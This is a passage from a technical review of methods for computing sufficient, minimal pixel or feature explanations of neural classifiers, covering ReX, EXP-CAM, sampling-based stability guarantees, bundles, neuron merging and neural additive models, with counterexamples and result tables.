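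The definition behind ReX requires a subset-minimal set, but the program returns an only approximately minimal one. Step 6 stops at the first set that restores the class and never tries to remove pixels again. The last pixel added was needed to restore the class, but some added earlier may be unnecessary. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the results as very close to minimal on real images, but they do not compare them with exact minimal sets.

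Removing each pixel in turn would not prove minimality either. In the altered network, masking any single pixel of (1, 1, 1) changes the class to B, so a deletion search would keep all three, even though {x1} alone is sufficient. Testing one pixel at a time works only if adding pixels to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, and this does not hold with a single baseline.

Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is a minimal baseline explanation is coNP-complete. Their construction is much like the one Bassan and colleagues use for fixed replacement values. Checking that a set keeps the class takes one run of the network, so the only hard part is ruling out smaller sets.

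Beam search has the same weakness, because it tries only a small fraction of the possible sets. Shitole and colleagues call it reasonable to assume that showing more of an image never lowers the network's confidence, but the ladybug example contradicts that assumption for at least some images.

### The equivalence with abductive explanations

Kelly and Chockler write that they prove "a causal explanation in our setting is equivalent to an abductive explanation". The proof covers explanations that must keep the class in every context from a given list, where a context is one way of setting the pixels outside the explanation. These explanations are stricter than the sets that ReX returns, which the proof does not cover.

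In the causal model of an image, each pixel is either original or masked, so the full set of contexts contains every mixture of the two. An abductive explanation must keep the class the same for every x in a domain D. The proof is little more than the observation that, if D contains exactly these mixtures, the causal and abductive definitions impose the same condition and both require subset-minimality.

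Real pixels also take values in between. Consider a network with two pixels and the score

s = x1 − 2·(x2 − ReLU(2·x2 − 1)) − 0.5,

with class A if s is above 0. For the image (1, 1) and a baseline of 0, fixing x1 gives a score of 0.5 whether x2 is original or masked, so {x1} is a causal explanation over all contexts. At x2 = 0.5 the score is −0.5 and the class is B. Over the full range, {x1} is therefore not a sufficient explanation.

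| Values allowed for n free pixels | Settings to cover | Checking one set |
|---|---|---|
| baseline only | 1 | one run |
| baseline or original, in any mixture | 2^n | coNP-complete |
| any of 256 levels | 256^n | coNP-complete |

Kelly and Chockler also describe a translation in which each feature keeps its whole range and the contexts cover the entire input space. The equivalence then holds without restricting features to two values, but the causal definition has become the abductive one in different notation. It is as hard to check as before, and a method that only runs the network has no quick way to check it.

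Their program tests only a small fraction of the mixtures. It adds pixels in ranked order and tests two images at each step, one showing only the chosen pixels and one masking only those. For n pixels, this is at most 2n of the 2^n possible images. The masking test is used to find "complete" explanations, which are pixel sets that keep the class when shown alone and change it when masked. Sets that also had to match the original confidence took up about 53% of the image on average, compared with 4% for sets that only had to keep the class.

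Two of the paper's other theoretical statements need correcting. According to one lemma, every explanation over many contexts is contained in some explanation for the single baseline. The altered three-pixel network is a counterexample, because its only baseline explanation is {x1}, while an explanation that covers all mixtures needs all three pixels. In fact, every explanation over many contexts contains some baseline explanation, so covering more contexts can add pixels to that baseline explanation but never remove them.

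The paper also describes abductive explanations as unsuitable for image classifiers because computing them effectively requires a monotonic or linear model. Deletion searches with a complete verifier need neither property, but their checks take too much computation on large networks.

### Optimised masks in EXP-CAM

*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) looks for small pixel sets by optimisation. For each image, it trains a small network that outputs a mask. The training rewards masks that preserve the class, the confidence and the activations inside the classifier, and it penalises large or scattered masks. One term fills the masked area with random Gaussian noise and penalises any change of class. The method needs gradients and internal activations as well as the classifier's output, but like ReX it calls no solver.

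On a three-layer convolutional network for MNIST, the masks kept only 1% to 2% of the pixels, or about 8 to 16 of 784. Suhail and colleagues show them next to abductive explanations that cover large regions of the same digits, and conclude that the masks are sharper and more faithful. They don't report an average size for the abductive explanations or a perturbation radius.

The two sizes are not directly comparable, because an abductive explanation must hold for every allowed setting of the free pixels, while an EXP-CAM mask has to work only on a black background and on the noise images drawn during training. Random noise rarely resembles a digit, but an adversary who chooses the free pixels could draw an entire 8 around a dozen fixed ones.

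Black backgrounds widen the gap on MNIST. Masking a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so a black-baseline explanation never needs to include the empty area around a digit. This smaller explanation can therefore leave out pixels the classification depends on, such as the dark ones in VeriX's explanation of a handwritten 2.

Suhail and colleagues describe their explanations as guaranteed to replicate the classifier's behaviour. Running the classifier on the masked image can confirm the class for that image, but the training guarantees nothing further. They leave formal guarantees of minimality to future work.

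### Guarantees from random samples

Random sampling can test a distribution of masked images rather than just one. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) start with a set of visible patches, restore up to r others at random and measure how often the class stays the same, a probability they call the stability rate.

With N independent samples, the observed rate is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ if

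N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

If no sample changes the class, fewer are enough to conclude that at most a share ε of all such additions would change it:

N ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε).

The table gives the number of samples for 95% confidence, which is δ = 0.05.

| ε | To estimate the rate | If no sample changes the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,995 |

These numbers hold for images and networks of any size, but only if someone chose the set before drawing the samples. If a search compares 1,000 sets and reports the best one, that set may have scored well by chance. Allowing for this raises the first entry from 185 to 530 samples per set.

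The number of samples needed can grow much more when the explanation itself is learned from them. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) derives a bound of about 2.9 million samples for an explanation that is a weighted sum of at most 5 out of 100 features, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, though far fewer were enough in its experiments.

Jin and colleagues tested vision transformers and ResNets on 2,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 196 patches. Each explanation consisted of the 49 patches that a heat-map method ranked highest. LIME and SHAP gave the most stable sets, ahead of gradient methods. But for one photograph of a sea turtle, adding three patches to LIME's explanation changed the prediction to "coral reef".

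They say that a test with no failures certifies "hard" stability, but they define hard stability to mean that no addition changes the class. With 49 patches visible and r = 10, about 10^13 additions could still change the class after 299 successful samples. About 93% of the samples restore exactly ten patches, because most possible additions have that size. Small additions like the three patches on the turtle photograph therefore need a separate test with a smaller r.

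The stability rate also measures agreement with the class of the masked image, which may differ from the class of the original image. One extra run of the network shows whether the two classes match.

An earlier method, MuS, gives a guarantee that covers every addition up to a certain size, but only for a modified classifier that averages the network's output over many randomly masked copies of the image. Averaging limits how much any one patch can affect the output. If each copy keeps a quarter of the patches, the guarantee extends to at most two added patches, and the averaged classifier is less accurate than the original. Jin and colleagues' sampling works on the original network and for much larger additions, but its guarantee allows exceptions.

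*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that probabilistic explanations, which allow exceptions, can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest exact ones. How informative the probability is depends on the distribution used to compute it. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) defines it as the share of inputs that get the same class, among those that actually occur and match the explanation. Matching photographs are hard to sample because hardly any two agree exactly on hundreds of pixels. Methods for images therefore paste the fixed pixels onto masked, noisy or unrelated backgrounds, and the resulting probability holds only for backgrounds of that type.

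## Making the exact problem easier: fewer features, smaller networks, simpler architectures

Methods that only run the network leave most settings of the free pixels untested. A solver covers all of them, and researchers have reduced the computation this takes without losing the proof by trying fewer features, shrinking the network, or choosing an architecture that is easier to analyse.

### Bundles of pixels

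In *Towards Formal Approximated Minimal Explanations of Neural Networks*, Bassan and Katz (2022) divide the image into bundles, usually superpixels, and fix or free each bundle as a whole. A deletion search then needs one check per bundle. With bundles of 4 by 4 pixels, the search makes 49 checks on an MNIST image instead of 784. The individual checks do not get easier, because every pixel in a free bundle still varies independently.

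The pixels in a sufficient set of bundles always form a sufficient explanation, but that explanation may not be minimal even when the set of bundles is. In the three-pixel network from the first section, {x1} is sufficient over the full range. If x1 and x2 form one bundle and x3 another, the only minimal sufficient set of bundles contains only the first bundle, so x2 stays fixed unnecessarily.

If any bundle in a minimal set is freed, the remaining bundles are no longer sufficient, so every sufficient explanation within the set contains at least one pixel from each bundle. A second deletion search over the pixels in those bundles would give a subset-minimal explanation. If 15 of the 49 blocks stay fixed, the second search checks their 240 pixels, and the two searches take 49 + 240 = 289 checks.

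Bassan and Katz compute a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation to judge how large their own are. They count the pixels that can each change the class on their own, all of which must stay fixed, and add the fewest pixels needed to include at least one from each pair that can change the class only together.

The earlier deletion search example used the score x1 + ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1) − 0.5 and the image (1, 1, 1). No single pixel can change the class, but changing x1 together with x2 or x3 can. Since x1 belongs to both pairs, the lower limit on the size of an explanation is 1. If the search returns {x2, x3}, that explanation is therefore at most twice as large as the smallest one. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs to check, but each check leaves only two pixels free.

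Bassan and Katz tested networks with hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, using the verifier Marabou with a limit of one hour per image. Free pixels could take any value. For each dataset, they chose the 100 images classified with the lowest confidence. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

| Dataset | Unit | Runs finished | Time (s) | Size relative to the smallest pixel explanation, at most |
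|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pixels | 16% | 3,265 | 1.61 |
| MNIST | bundles | 100% | 115 | 5.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | pixels | 100% | 141 | 1.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | bundles | 100% | 120 | 1.62 |

The figure of 5.13 probably exaggerates the downside of bundles, because a bundle that must stay fixed adds only one pixel to the lower limit. However, all four ratios could be too low, because Bassan and Katz choose pixels from the pairs with a greedy method that may pick up to twice as many as necessary. Only half its result is a safe lower limit, and they do not mention halving it.

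Bundles also work within a radius ε, because the argument about their union does not depend on the domain. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses bundles of three features, the colour values of a single pixel, which are fixed or freed together. This reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 features to 1,024.

### Merging neurons and restoring them

The main contribution of *Explaining, Fast and Slow* is to run most checks on a smaller network. For each check, the method computes an interval for each neuron that contains all its possible outputs. It removes a group of neurons that behave similarly and adds the range of their possible contributions to the biases of the next layer. The smaller, abstract network outputs an interval for each logit.

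For every allowed image, the original network's logits lie inside these intervals. This holds layer by layer, because each removed neuron's true contribution lies within the range that replaced it. If the lowest possible logit of the original class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, the original network also predicts that class. An explanation of the abstract network is therefore sufficient for the original one.

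The reverse does not hold, because a set can be sufficient and still fail the check. In the three-pixel network with x1 fixed at 1, the score is 1.5 − h1 − h2. Within a radius of 0.6, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 0.6. Replacing both neurons with that interval gives a score of at least 0.3, which proves that {x1} is sufficient within that radius. Over the full range, the lower limit falls to −0.5, as it did with interval propagation, so the check fails although {x1} is still sufficient.

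When a check fails, the method takes a counterexample for the abstract network and runs the original network on it. If the class changes, the pixel stays fixed. Otherwise, the method restores some of the removed neurons and repeats the check. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at a time, up to the full network. Later checks start from the size that last succeeded, because checks become harder as more pixels become free.

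The next table compares this with an ordinary deletion search. The sizes are averages with a time limit of 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

| Dataset | ε | Time, ordinary (s) | Time, merging (s) | Pixels at the limit, ordinary | Pixels at the limit, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 208 | 122 | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 449 | 308 |
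| GTSRB | 0.01 | 23,504 | 10,235 | 502 | 231 |

If both searches finish, they return the same explanation, so merging saves time but makes explanations smaller only when time runs out. The proof that the explanations match assumes that every check on the full network ends in a proof or a counterexample.

Restoring neurons gradually works better than fixing the network's size in advance. After 100 seconds on the MNIST network, the gradual method gave explanations averaging 204 pixels, compared with 286 for the best fixed size tested, 50% of the neurons. Keeping only 10% gave 507 pixels because the intervals were too wide, and keeping 90% gave 373 because the checks were slow.

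Merging reduced the time by 25% to 29% on three CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size, so the saving doesn't seem to grow with the network. The radii are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, so the CIFAR-10 guarantee covers no ordinary stored image except the original.

### One subnetwork per feature

In a neural additive model (NAM), each feature has its own small network, and the score is the sum of their outputs:

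s = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn).

The losses from freeing different features add up, as in a perceptron, so fixing the features with the largest losses gives a smallest explanation. Each loss is harder to compute than in a perceptron because that feature's function can rise and fall several times within the allowed range, but the function has only one input.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, find a smallest explanation in two stages:

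1. For each feature, use a verifier to narrow down the lowest value that its function can reach. Each call halves the interval that contains this value. Stop when the intervals are narrow enough to rank the features by loss.
2. Use binary search to find how many features can vary together, starting with the smallest losses. This takes about log2(n) checks of the whole model.

If a function's interval starts with a width of 8 and must shrink to 0.01, the first stage takes about ten calls for that feature. With 784 such features and one processor for each, the first stage takes ten rounds and the second takes about ten more checks. A single processor would need 7,840 calls for the first stage, though on very small networks. Nearly equal losses take longer to rank, but for ReLU models the number of calls grows at most linearly with the size of the model's description.

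The published pseudocode for the binary search, taken literally, returns the features that can vary, but the surrounding text makes clear that it should return those that must stay fixed.

Bassan and colleagues tested the method on three tabular medical and financial datasets. They compared it with deletion searches that tried features either in their listed order or from least to most sensitive. The table gives average explanation sizes and times.

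| Dataset | Smallest explanation | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

On CREDIT, explanations found with the sensitivity order were already very close to the smallest size. On FICO HELOC, the new method was slower than both deletion searches.

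The verifier mattered even for functions of one input. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, explanations took 5 to 7 seconds, but a verifier confirmed that only 31% of them were sufficient on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC. Samples can miss a narrow dip in a function, and a smallest explanation leaves little margin for such errors.

None of these tests involved explaining an image, and NAMs are poorly suited to images because each pixel has the same effect whatever surrounds it, so the model cannot recognise an edge. A NAM cannot even compute the distance between two pixel values, which the three-pixel network uses. For any sum f2(x2) + f3(x3), the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as those at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but for the distance the totals are 0 and 2.

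### What interactions do to the problem

Refaeli and colleagues allow each subnetwork, or component, to depend on several features. A model's order is the largest number of features in any component, so an ordinary NAM has order 1. They proved that finding a smallest explanation is Σ2p-hard even when the order is limited to a certain constant. Because different components can share features, the problem can be as hard with small components as it is for ordinary networks.

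Their example has two components that both depend on x2. The original input is (1, 0, 1), and x1 and x3 are fixed.

| x2 | First component | Second component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 either way, so {x1, x3} is sufficient. The lowest values of the two components add up to −4, which would suggest that the class can change, but reaching both values requires x2 to be 1 and 0 at once. Interval propagation and the abstract network have the same error when they allow h1 and h2 to both reach 1.

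One remedy is to define explanations more strictly. Refaeli and colleagues call a set of features strongly sufficient if the class stays the same even when the free features can take different values in each component. Every strongly sufficient set is sufficient, but some sufficient sets, such as {x1, x3}, are not strongly sufficient. Under the stricter definition, the losses of the components add up again.

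A MILP can then find a smallest strongly sufficient set. For each component and each subset of its features, the method first computes the loss, which is the most that the component can lower the score when that subset is free. The MILP has a binary variable for each feature, indicating whether it is fixed, and further variables that select the matching loss for each component. It minimises the number of fixed features while keeping the total loss no larger than the original score. Unlike a big-M encoding, this MILP contains no ReLUs.

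In practice, a verifier gives only lower and upper limits on each loss. The method solves the MILP once with each set of limits. If both solutions have the same size, the one based on the upper limits is a smallest strongly sufficient set. Otherwise, the verifier tightens the limits and the method tries again.

The number of losses rises steeply with the order, because a component with k features has 2^k − 1 non-empty subsets. Including a component for every pair of pixels in an MNIST image would require computing about 920,000 losses. Components for every group of three would add about 560 million.

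The method finds a smallest explanation in the ordinary sense if the interactions are sparse. It merges all components that share a feature, directly or through other components, into one group. No feature then belongs to two groups, so the losses of different groups add up exactly. A group of s features requires computing up to 2^s − 1 losses, each on the merged group.

| How features interact | How losses combine | Finding a smallest explanation |
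|---|---|---|
| not at all | one loss per feature, added up | rank the features, then binary search |
| within separate groups of at most s | up to 2^s − 1 losses per group, added up | MILP |
| within small overlapping groups | cannot simply be added | Σ2p-hard |
| without restriction | cannot simply be added | Σ2p-complete |

Images probably don't fit the sparse case. If every pixel shares a component with its neighbour, merging puts all 784 pixels in one group, which requires 2^784 − 1 losses. Separate blocks of 2 by 2 pixels would need only 2,940 losses, but the network could not compare pixels across block borders.

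The experiments again used tabular data, with nine datasets, models of order 2 and a radius of 0.1. The next table gives four of the results for sparse models, with sizes as a percentage of the number of features.

| Dataset | Smallest explanation | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 21%, 710 s | 55%, 2,991 s | 62%, 3,216 s |
| German Credit | 31%, 216 s | 66%, 3,064 s | 55%, 1,619 s |
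| COMPAS | 20%, 40 s | 32%, 1,334 s | 24%, 168 s |
| California Housing | 16%, 50 s | 17%, 10 s | 16%, 10 s |

The new method's explanations were the smallest on average on all nine datasets. But the deletion searches on HELOC took nearly an hour on average, so many may have reached a time limit with features still untested. On California Housing, where deletion took ten seconds, the sizes were almost the same. The large differences are therefore weak evidence that the smallest explanations are much smaller than subset-minimal ones.

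For non-sparse models, the strongly sufficient sets had the lowest average size on only four of the nine datasets. Higher orders improved accuracy slightly on a bike-sharing dataset, from 91.6% at order 2 to 93.0% at order 4. The method solved every case at orders 2 and 3, where the largest groups had four and five features, but had much more difficulty at order 4, with groups of up to six.

### Training a network to output its own explanation

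In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network to produce its own explanations. A second output gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and the pixels with at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network processes each image twice, the second time with the chosen pixels unchanged and the others altered. Training penalises wrong classifications, changes of class in the second run, and large explanations.

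The changes depend on the kind of sufficiency wanted. For sufficiency within a radius, an adversarial attack alters the free pixels by up to 0.12. The table shows how often the resulting explanations withstood such attacks on test images.

| Dataset | Pixels in the explanation | Withstood the attack | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
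| ImageNet | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 |

An explanation takes about 0.1 milliseconds or less to compute, even for ImageNet. But the middle column gives only an upper limit on how often the explanations are sufficient, because an attack can miss counterexamples.

This attack seems to have missed many insufficient explanations. On an ordinary MNIST network, 97.5% of the explanations from Anchors also withstood it. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* checked Anchors' MNIST explanations with a verifier, and only 25% were sufficient, even though the radius was just 0.01. The networks were different, but a smaller radius should make explanations sufficient more often.

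The MNIST explanations are small partly because the pixels outside them can change by at most 0.12, which leaves most of the digit visible. When Bassan, Eliav and Gur instead trained a network to keep its class with those pixels set to black, the average explanation grew from 1.4% of the image to 24%.

A verifier could determine whether one of these explanations is sufficient with a single check. The average MNIST explanation has about 11 pixels, so about 11 more checks would show whether it is also subset-minimal. That is far fewer than the 784 checks in a deletion search, but each would leave more than 770 pixels free, which makes proving sufficiency especially slow.
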